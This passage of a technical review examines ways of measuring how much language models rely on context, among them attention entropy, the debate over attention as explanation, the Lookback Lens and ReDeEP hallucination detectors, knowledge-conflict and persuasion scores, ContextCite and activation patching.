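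Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights is therefore a reasonable control, but it may not remove the effect of every sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a word occurs many times in a row, its repetitions can attract about as much attention as the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that even with a separate sink built into the model, the first token still received most of the sink attention in some heads.

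Oh and Schuler used a more general control, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the token would contribute and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a contribution of length 0.1, and two words each have a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of length 1. The adjusted weights are 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.09. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, most of their attention measures correlated above 0.85 with the adjusted versions, so the adjustment made less difference than this example might suggest. It still generally improved their predictions of human reading times.

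### Averaging over heads

Roy and colleagues averaged entropy over the heads in a layer, but this average can be low even when the layer draws on many words. Suppose a layer has four heads, and each gives all its attention to a different word. Every head has an entropy of 0, so the average is 0, even though the layer draws equally on four words. If we average the heads' weights before calculating the entropy, the result is 1.39.

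This example matters because the prediction is about how much of the context an abstract word draws on. Different heads could focus on different words, which would give the model more context without raising its average entropy. Calculating entropy both ways would reveal this. The second calculation would still need a correction for the sink, since most heads share the same one.

Averaging also gives an idle head as much influence as one that performs a specific function. Ryu and Lewis, whose work Oh and Schuler built on, found in 2021 that one head that linked verbs to their subjects had higher entropy in sentences where people tend to confuse the subject with another noun. When they combined many heads, the measure predicted ordinary reading times only weakly. Researchers could correlate each head's entropy with concreteness separately, then check on new text whether the heads with the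 strongest correlations remain the strongest. The check is needed because some of the 70B model's 5,120 heads would show strong correlations by chance.

### Split words and rare words

Giving each piece of a split word the whole word's concreteness score can also distort the correlation. Suppose a model splits "catapult" into "cata" and "pult". The second piece may attend strongly to the first because the model has to combine them into a word. Its entropy would then be low because the word was split, regardless of how concrete the word is. This would create a negative correlation between concreteness and entropy if concrete words were split more often than abstract ones, and a positive correlation if they were split less often.

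Oh and Schuler added up the entropies of a word's pieces. This has a different drawback, because a word split into three pieces will tend to get a higher total than a word kept whole. Using only words that the model keeps whole avoids both problems but excludes many rare words. Another option is to use only the last piece, since the model has not seen the entire word until then.

Word frequency may matter more. In Oh and Schuler's data, the attention measures had a correlation of about 0.5 with rarity, which is much stronger than any of the correlations with concreteness in the Llama models. Part of it may come from adding up the pieces of rare words. But even a weak association between concreteness and rarity could produce the Llama results. If concreteness affects entropy only through rarity, then

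$$r_{\text{concreteness, entropy}} = r_{\text{concreteness, rarity}} \times r_{\text{rarity, entropy}}$$

If rarity and entropy have a correlation of 0.5, a correlation of only −0.2 between concreteness and rarity would be enough to produce a correlation of −0.10 between concreteness and entropy, which is the mean for the 90B model.

Grammatical words could have a similar effect. An unlisted article such as "the" scores 0 for concreteness, lower than "justice". If the analysis included these words, the correlation might mostly reflect a difference between articles and nouns. Repeating the analysis on nouns alone, with frequency, position and number of pieces in the same statistical model, would show how much of the correlation is due to concreteness.

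### What else attention entropy predicts

Attention entropy has been more successful in other research, but the results do not support treating it as a measure of context reliance. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies parallel context encoding, which splits a long context into pieces, processes each piece independently, and lets only the final question attend to all of them. This saves computation, but Llama 3.1 8B was not trained this way.

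Performance fell sharply as the number of pieces increased. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy at retrieving a planted fact was 99.5% with normal processing, 81.6% with four pieces and 2.2% with 16. The entropy of the question's tokens rose with the number of pieces. On a text-prediction test, the correlation between entropy and the model's error was about 0.95.

This correlation did not show what caused the decline, so Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of lowering entropy. The first put the same short prefix, which could be just line breaks, before every piece to give them a shared sink. The second restricted the question's attention to the two pieces with the highest attention scores. Both methods lowered entropy and recovered some of the lost performance. But each also changes other things, such as which tokens the question can attend to, so the improvement may not be due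 to lower entropy itself.

These results suggest the opposite of Roy and colleagues' interpretation, which is that high entropy means a word relies more on its context. Zhang and colleagues used the same 8B text model and found that entropy was highest when the model was failing to find the necessary information in the context. They describe high entropy as a sign of "more global contextual understanding" when they define it, but as a sign of uncertainty and confusion when they discuss their results.

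Difficulty may be the common factor. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave six models with 2 to 7 billion parameters 200 reasoning problems each, and averaged attention entropy over all heads and layers. They measured how easy each problem was by how many of 14 models solved it. Easiness correlated with entropy at between −0.41 and −0.48, so attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems. Usama and Chang note that this is only a correlation. The problems ranged from school mathematics to completing everyday descriptions, and they describe no control for prompt length in the main text. If the harder problems were also longer, the causal mask alone would tend to raise their entropy.

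Attention entropy is also somewhat related to how long people take to read words. Oh and Schuler tested whether it predicted reading times after accounting for word length, word frequency and how improbable each word was under GPT-2. In one dataset, 181 people read stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next. They took 6.87 milliseconds longer per word for each standard deviation increase in the adjusted entropy. The effect was not significant in the other dataset, which recorded the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials.

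Roy and colleagues cite other studies that link attention weights to eye movements, and conclude that attention can stand in for the effort people put into understanding a word. The reading-time result, which uses a version of entropy with controls that their analysis lacks, gives this idea limited support. But effort is different from reliance on context. A reader may slow down at "justice" because the sentence gives no clue to what kind of justice it means. A model's attention might be diffuse at that word for the same reason, and removing the sentence would then make little difference to how the model interpreted the word.

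## Attention as evidence that context was used

Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, but not which tokens receive it. A more direct way to test whether a model used a passage is to measure how much attention the passage receives. If a model attends mostly to "Ripe bananas are blue" and then answers "blue", that attention may be evidence that the sentence produced the answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether this kind of inference is valid, and some have since used attention to detect answers that a passage does not support.

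### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They mostly used BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then weighted each state, and the model predicted from the weighted sum. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

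If attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's input, and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. Across the tasks, the average rank correlation with attention was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the gradient and between 0.05 and 0.44 for deletion. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with the gradient was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

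Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". Another set of weights emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score for the review stayed at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They searched systematically for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights that were almost as different as two distributions can be. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in those records were strong evidence.

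A BiLSTM passes information between words, which helps explain these results. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and negative numbers favour a negative review. The state at "waste" is −2, but the state at "was" may also be −2 because it includes information from "waste". With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is −2, and it is still −2 if we swap the weights. The prediction depends on "waste" in both cases, but the weights no longer show that.

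Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them, then chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number, the prediction, the same. Their search showed that other weights would give the same prediction, but not that a trained model would produce them.

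Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models that had to weight every word equally. F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on identifying diabetes. They dropped the two news tasks, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these models, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were less remarkable than they seemed.

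Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. These adversarial models succeeded on all four remaining tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without seeing its neighbours, to test whether the adversarial weights were as informative as the originals. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

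| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned for itself, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversaries' weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The comparison is a little unfair for diabetes, because the adversary in this test had an F1 of 0.690, lower than the original model's.

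The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a large weight on a word is not enough to show that the word was responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, but agreed that very different weights can sometimes support the same predictions. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. Attention must be a faithful explanation to be used as a measure of context reliance.

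### Why a large weight can carry little information

A weight is only half of what a token contributes. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues wrote the output of an attention head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's final transformation. They measured a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, $\|A_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$.

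Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "blue" a weight of 0.2. If the transformed vector is $(0.3, 0.4)$ for "the" and $(4, 3)$ for "blue", their lengths are 0.5 and 5. Multiplying each vector by its weight gives contributions of $(0.24, 0.32)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, with lengths of 0.4 and 1. "Blue" therefore contributes two and a half times as much as "the", even though it has a quarter of the weight.

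Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. BERT places a separator token between passages, and earlier researchers had found that this token receives very large attention weights. For separators, the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a head that gave a separator more weight usually took a shorter vector from it. Separators generally contributed little despite their large weights. In Llama models, the very short value vectors of attention sinks similarly offset their large weights.

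Common words also contributed less. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. If concrete and abstract words differ in frequency, they could therefore receive similar weights but make quite different contributions, and an analysis of weights alone would miss the difference.

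The length of a contribution is still an imperfect guide to its effect. In the example, suppose the model's preference for answering "blue" over "yellow" depends only on the first number in the vector. A third token that contributed $(0, 2)$ would make the longest contribution of the three, but have no direct effect on that preference. Two long contributions can also cancel if they point in opposite directions.

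### From one attention layer to many

The models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, whose weights applied directly to the states used for the prediction. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, so there is no single set of weights to inspect. Information can also reach the answer indirectly. At an early layer, attention might copy information from "blue" in the passage to the question mark in "What colour is a ripe banana?" At a later layer, the last token might attend to the question mark and not to "blue", even though "blue" determined the answer.

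The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate over attention as unlikely to end soon. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why researchers should continue it. If the aim is to find out how much each input token affected a prediction, saliency methods already estimate this, for example from gradients.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the model's internal workings altogether. They score the importance of a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with and without knowledge of that token:

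$$\text{importance} = \log\frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{whole prompt})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with the token unknown})}$$

The denominator is the answer's probability averaged over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the passage is "Ripe bananas are blue", and the model answers "blue" with a probability of 0.9. For the last word of the passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "yellow", 0.25 to "sweet" and 0.05 to "blue". If the probability of answering "blue" is 0.01 when the passage ends in either of the other two words, the denominator is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.0545$. The importance of "blue" is then $\ln(0.9/0.0545) = 2.8$.

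This score is much closer to the definition of context reliance than an attention weight, because it depends on what the model would output given different input. But it measures the effect of only one token at a time. If the passage contained the sentence about blue bananas twice, hiding "blue" in one copy might change little, and each copy would seem unimportant.

### Lookback Lens

Even if attention does not explain an answer, it may still help show when the answer is unsupported. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) uses it to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the supplied text does not support. The method is based on the idea that a model may be more likely to invent details when it attends less to the source and more to what it has already written.

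For each head, they average the attention weights on the context tokens, $\bar A_{\text{context}}$, and on the tokens generated so far, $\bar A_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

$$LR = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

Lookback Lens calculates this ratio for every head at every generated token, then averages each head's ratios over a span of the response. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 1,024 averages, one per head. A logistic regression with a coefficient for each head uses them to estimate the probability that the source supports the span.

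Because the ratio compares averages per token, it depends on the length of the response. Suppose a head always gives half its attention to a 100-token passage and half to the response. After 10 generated tokens, the average is 0.005 for the passage and 0.05 for the response, so the ratio is 0.09. After 50 tokens, the response average falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 0.33, although the head still divides its attention the same way. If models tend to invent details at a particular point in a response, a classifier could learn partly from position. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only position would show how much of its performance position could explain.

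An attention sink can also distort the ratio. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the starting marker, 0.02 to the other 99 tokens of the prompt, and 0.18 to 10 generated tokens, the ratio is 0.31 if the marker is counted as context and 0.01 if it is left out.

To train and test the detector, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat summarise 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and marked the unsupported parts of the rest. It agreed with human judgements on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

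The main comparison was with a similar classifier that used the model's hidden states instead of its attention. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a supported piece of text above an unsupported one. In the first two columns of results, GPT-4o's annotations set the boundaries of each piece of text. In the last two, the detector scored fixed chunks of eight tokens, which could contain both supported and unsupported words.

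| Detector | Training task | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Chunks, same task | Chunks, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback ratios | summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

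Chuang and colleagues conclude that lookback ratios work slightly better than hidden states and transfer better to new tasks. The transfer claim holds in three of the four comparisons, but hidden states scored about 0.10 higher on chunks when the task stayed the same. An existing model that compares texts without using Llama's internals scored 0.766 on marked spans in summaries and 0.586 on marked spans in answers. The lower scores on chunks matter most in practice, because nobody marks the spans in advance. With a score of 0.66 on a new task, the detector would rank a supported chunk above an unsupported one only about two times out of three.

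Some heads have negative coefficients, which means that a higher lookback ratio counts against the statement when the other heads' ratios stay the same. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads help keep a response consistent with itself. Many of the 1,024 ratios may also be closely related, in which case a negative coefficient may only correct for overlap between heads. When the detector used only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, its score for transfer from questions to summaries fell from 0.853 to 0.754. With the 100 coefficients largest in absolute value, the score was 0.828. Adding up all the attention on the passage would therefore be a poor substitute for the trained detector.

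The detector also worked on a different model, though less well. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a regression that converted its ratios into those of the 7B model. The detector trained on the 7B model then scored 0.806 on questions, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the 13B model itself. When both the model and the task changed, it scored between 0.735 and 0.782. *LEMON* (2026) continues this work with a method that learns from attention maps and is meant to monitor language models that were not in its training data.

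Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve responses. They had Llama generate eight possible continuations at a time, each eight tokens long, and kept the one with the best detector score. On XSum, another collection of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The text-comparison model reached a similar 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, while the detector was trained on about 1,000. The method selected among continuations without changing the attention weights, so the improvement doesn't show that more attention to the article would have made the summaries more accurate.

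### ReDeEP

A model may attend to the right part of a passage and still give an unsupported answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to separately measure how much a model uses the passage and how much it adds from parametric knowledge.

The external context score starts with the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention from a head. It averages these tokens' last-layer hidden states and takes the cosine similarity between that average and the response token's last-layer hidden state. The score is high when the head attends to part of the passage that resembles what the model is writing.

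The parametric knowledge score measures the effect of each layer's feed-forward network, which processes every token separately after attention has moved information between tokens. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what a model has learned. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state before and after the network into probabilities for every possible next token. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ.

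Suppose a hidden state gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "yellow" 0.4 before the feed-forward network, and "blue" 0.2 and "yellow" 0.8 after it. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.09, and it would be the same if the network had made the reverse change. The score measures how much the network changed the prediction, but doesn't show whether the change came from memory or from processing information in the passage.

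ReDeEP combines the scores into a single number for token $t$:

$$\mathcal H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in C} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

Here $P$ and $E$ are the parametric and context scores, $F$ is a selected set of layers, $C$ is a selected set of heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive coefficients. The average over all tokens in a response estimates how likely the response is to contain unsupported statements. A second version divides the passage and the response into chunks, uses attention to pair them, and compares the texts of each pair using vectors from a separate embedding model.

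Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people marked the unsupported statements, and on part of another collection, Dolly, in which the supplied texts were accurate. The table shows AUROCs, and its last column gives the best result among the other methods they tried.

| Model | Dataset | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
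| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

At least one version of ReDeEP did best in every row, but its lead on RAGTruth was small. The leads on Dolly were larger, but several of the published detection rates for Llama 2 7B are multiples of 1/58, which suggests that the test included only about 58 unsupported responses. Four of the other methods also have identical scores for the 7B and 13B models, which may be an error, but none of them was the best alternative to ReDeEP in any row.

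Much of the success of ReDeEP's chunk version comes from comparing texts, since attention only determines which parts of the passage to compare with the response. It is also unclear whether ReDeEP is better than Lookback Lens, because Sun and colleagues did not test Lookback Lens and the scores in the two papers come from different data.

Sun and colleagues examined unsupported statements in responses from Llama 2 7B. For each statement, they identified the part of the source that received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it contained the information that the response contradicted. GPT-4o judged that it did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attended to the right information and then lost it in later processing. The figure may be too high, because GPT-4o was shown an explanation of the error first. But if it is even roughly right, attention to the relevant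 part of the source is weak evidence that the model used it correctly.

Sun and colleagues also tested for cause and effect by replacing the attention scores with random numbers in 32 heads that tend to copy information from one token to another. This lowered the probability of the model's originally correct responses more than doing the same to nearby heads did. The copying heads therefore help produce correct responses. However, the random numbers disrupted attention to every token, so the test does not isolate attention to the passage.

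ReDeEP then tries to prevent errors. When a token's ReDeEP score exceeds a threshold, the method increases the output of the copying heads and reduces that of the selected feed-forward networks. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses to be more truthful overall. Since the method made both changes together, either could have been responsible for the improvement.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) extends this approach with semantic entropy, which has little in common with attention entropy despite the similar name. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers usually have a model answer the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how evenly they are spread over the groups. If half the answers mean "yellow" and half mean "blue", the entropy is 0.69, whatever the attention weights were.

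### How these measures differ from attention entropy

Unlike entropy, the lookback ratio depends on which tokens receive the attention. Suppose a head can attend to two passage tokens and two generated tokens. If the passage tokens get weights of 0.7 and 0.1 and the generated tokens get 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the lookback ratio is 0.8. If we swap the 0.7 with the weight on one of the generated tokens, the entropy is still 0.94 nats, but the ratio falls to 0.2.

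Chuang et al. and Sun et al. also checked their measures against labelled responses. Roy et al. correlated attention entropy with concreteness, which cannot show whether high entropy accompanies greater use of the context. Researchers could easily test entropy the same way as the lookback ratio, by calculating it for every head and training the same classifier on the same responses. If entropy predicted unsupported statements well, it would carry some information about support, and the signs of the classifier's coefficients would suggest whether diffuse attention accompanies supported or unsupported statements.

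The lookback ratio could not simply replace entropy in the Llama study, because most of the benchmark questions had no separate passage and the prompt told the models to answer with a single letter or number. When a model generates its first token, it has no earlier response tokens to attend to, so *LEMON* sets the average attention on them to 0, which makes the ratio 1 for every head and question. On BoolQ, researchers could instead measure the share of attention on the sentence that contains the answer and compare it with the share on other sentences of the same length and position.

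### What successful detection shows

If an attention-based detector scores well on new responses, attention carries information about whether the source supports a statement. The detector is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But the finding is limited to the kinds of response in the test, since scores were low on chunks from a new task.

The labels record evidential grounding, not context reliance, so a supported answer counts the same whether it came from the passage or from memory. This matters little when memory doesn't help much, as when the model summarizes a news article it has never seen. It matters more for general-knowledge questions, which the model may be able to answer from memory.

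Sun and colleagues selected questions that Llama 2 7B could answer correctly without documents, then examined its responses when it had them. These responses had higher external context scores than responses with unsupported statements. They interpret this as better use of the documents. But a correct answer from memory would also resemble the relevant part of the documents, which could raise the score even if the model had not used them.

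Predicting an error also doesn't show what caused it. For example, a difficult article might lead a model both to attend more to its own earlier words and to invent details. The lookback ratio would then predict the invented details, but forcing the model to attend to the article might not prevent them.

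## Intervention experiments: changing the context or the model's internal state

To find out what produced an answer, researchers can change the context, which tests context reliance directly. They can also change a hidden state or an attention head while the model runs, which helps locate the parts of the model that carry information from the context to the answer.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

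In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced names in passages so that the text contradicted what a model had learned. If a passage says that the capital of France is London, a model that answers "London" has followed the passage, and one that answers "Paris" has used its parametric knowledge. Researchers often summarise such tests with the memorization ratio, the share of contradictory passages for which a model keeps its original answer.

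A ratio of 0.3 doesn't mean the model followed the passage in the other 70% of cases, because it may have given a third answer. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which covers contradictions in images as well as text, separately counts answers that match neither source.

The result also depends on how the passage is written. Swapping a single name can make a passage incoherent, such as when it calls London the capital of France and then describes the Seine. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluent contradictory passages 96% of the time. In its own tests with a single passage, four of the five models followed the passage 94% to 100% of the time, and the certainty of their parametric knowledge made little difference.

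When a model changes its answer after a passage is added, it may not have relied on what the passage said. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that even irrelevant text could displace a correct answer, and that this happened in more than 60% of cases across six models. For example, a model might name the director of *The Dark Knight* correctly, then fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. If we only compare answers with and without a passage, we can therefore mistake the effect of adding any text for the effect of its content. A better comparison keeps the passage and changes only the fact in question.

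The effect of a contradictory passage also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that contradictions did not harm performance on tasks that required no knowledge, but did on tasks that required answers contrary to what the model had learned. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on the latter tasks when the passage made an implausible contradictory claim than when there was no contradiction. On tasks that called for parametric knowledge, implausible passages did less harm than plausible ones because the models were more likely to ignore them, though the same tendency can lower scores on tasks that depend on the passage.

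### Persuasion and susceptibility

A test that records only the final answer misses smaller effects of a passage. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the change in the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score of context $c$ for question $q$ is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

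This is the KL divergence between the answer probabilities after context $c$ and the average probabilities over all the contexts in the test. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of those contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Suppose we test the question about ripe bananas with ten equally likely contexts. After "Ripe bananas are blue", the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "yellow" 0.2. The other nine contexts are about other subjects, and after each of them the model gives "yellow" a probability of 1. The average probabilities over the ten contexts are 0.08 for "blue" and 0.92 for "yellow". The context about blue bananas has a persuasion score of $0.8\ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.92) = 1.54$ nats, and each of the others scores $\ln(1/0.92) = 0.083$. The susceptibility of the question is the mean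 score, $(1.54 + 9 \times 0.083)/10 = 0.23$.

The choice of contexts matters because it determines the average. If five of the ten contexts were the blue sentence, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.6. The blue sentence would score 0.33 and each unrelated sentence would score 0.51, even though the model's response to each sentence would be unchanged. Susceptibility scores can therefore be compared across questions only if the questions had similar sets of contexts.

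Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries. For each, they used 50 real and 50 invented entities and 600 short contexts, six mentioning each entity. They gave these to six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole answers.

Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts that did not. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95% to 100% of the open questions and 83% to 100% of the yes/no questions. In the model examined most closely, answers to questions about entities that appeared often in the training data were less susceptible to the context. Comparing context reliance between concrete and abstract words would therefore require controlling for frequency, since a model may rely less on the context for frequent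 words, whether concrete or abstract.

Du and colleagues also tested whether contexts that changed the model's answer to match them had higher persuasion scores than contexts that left the answer alone. The difference was significant for 59% of the topics with open questions but only 34% with yes/no questions. The score measures how much a context shifts the probabilities of the answers, which can be a lot without changing the most likely answer, or very little while changing it. A context that raises the probability of "yes" from an average of 0.55 to 0.95 scores 0.41, but "yes" was already the most likely answer. One that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the most likely answer but scores only 0.02.

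The persuasion score also does not show which way the answer moved. A sentence about blue bananas could score highly by making the model answer "green". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer a context brings the answer probabilities to a chosen target.

### Deleting parts of the context

A persuasion score applies to a whole context, but only one or two sentences in a long document may matter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds them by deleting sentences. It distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a response, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the text that supports it. This matches the distinction between context reliance and evidential grounding. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can contribute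 to a wrong answer without supporting it.

ContextCite starts with a response that the model has already given. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the context and calculates the probability that the model would now give the same response. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a linear regression:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{response} \mid v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

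Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still in the context and 0 if it isn't, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The regression includes a penalty that sets many of the scores to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. If a sentence has a score of 3, deleting it should divide the odds of the response by $e^3$, or about 20. A response probability of 0.9 would fall to about 0.31.

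The main drawback is that the model has to process the context again for each selection. Deleting one sentence at a time from a 98-sentence context takes 98 extra runs. In one example of that length, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32, because each run tested many sentences at once. Using up to 256 runs could improve the scores. The method also requires the probability of a given response, so it works only where the model's token probabilities are available.

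Deleting random groups also helps when a passage repeats information. Suppose two sentences both say that ripe bananas are blue. The logit is 2 if at least one of them remains and −2 if neither does. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, but a regression over all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each sentence a score of 2. The regression correctly predicts that deleting both will lower the logit by 4, but wrongly predicts that deleting one will lower it by 2, because a linear model can't represent the fact that either sentence is enough.

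Deletion can also make the remaining text unclear. In the passage "The banana was ripe. It was blue", deleting the first sentence leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. The first sentence may then get a high score because the second is unclear without it, even though the first contains no information about colour.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and summaries of news articles. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the original response became. With only 32 selections, ContextCite did as well as or better than the other methods they tried. They also planted instructions in the context that made the model give a particular response, so they knew which text was responsible. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

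### Checking attention against deletion

One of the other methods scored each sentence by the average attention its tokens received across all heads and layers. For Llama 3 8B, deleting the sentences with the most attention reduced the probability of the response almost as much as deleting the ones that ContextCite chose, but the attention method did much worse for Phi-3-mini. Attention can therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model relied on, but researchers have to check this for each model.

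This comparison used the attention weights of particular sentences, not attention entropy. Researchers could test entropy in a similar way with the BoolQ questions from the Llama study. They would calculate the entropy for each question with its passage, then change the relevant fact in the passage and measure how much the answer probabilities changed. If higher-entropy questions showed larger changes after controlling for passage length and attention sinks, entropy would be a usable sign of context reliance. The concreteness correlations would then be evidence about how much different words depend on context.

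The same test would work with a geometric measure, the displacement of a word's hidden state, in place of entropy. The earlier steering experiments did not test whether the words whose hidden states shift most with context are also the words for which the model relies on context most.

### Activation patching

Deleting a sentence from the context can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the information reaches the answer. To study how, researchers use activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another.

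*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) used pairs of prompts with the same passage and question but different instructions. For example, the passage might state that the capital of France is London, and the question might ask for the capital of France. The correct answer is "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore the context and "London" if it is to use only the context.

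Researchers run the model on the "ignore" prompt and save its internal states. They then run it on the "listen" prompt, but replace the state at a chosen layer and token with the saved one. The later layers then run as usual. If the answer changes from "London" to "Paris", the substituted state contained something that can determine which source the model uses. Because the prompts differ only in the instruction, the effect can't come from a difference in the passage or the question.

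Researchers can use the same procedure to answer other questions by choosing different pairs of prompts. Minder and colleagues also paired a prompt about France with one about Italy, both with the instruction to ignore the context, to find where the model retrieved "Paris" or "Rome" from its parametric knowledge. To find where it took an answer from the passage, they kept the question about France and changed the capital named in the passage.

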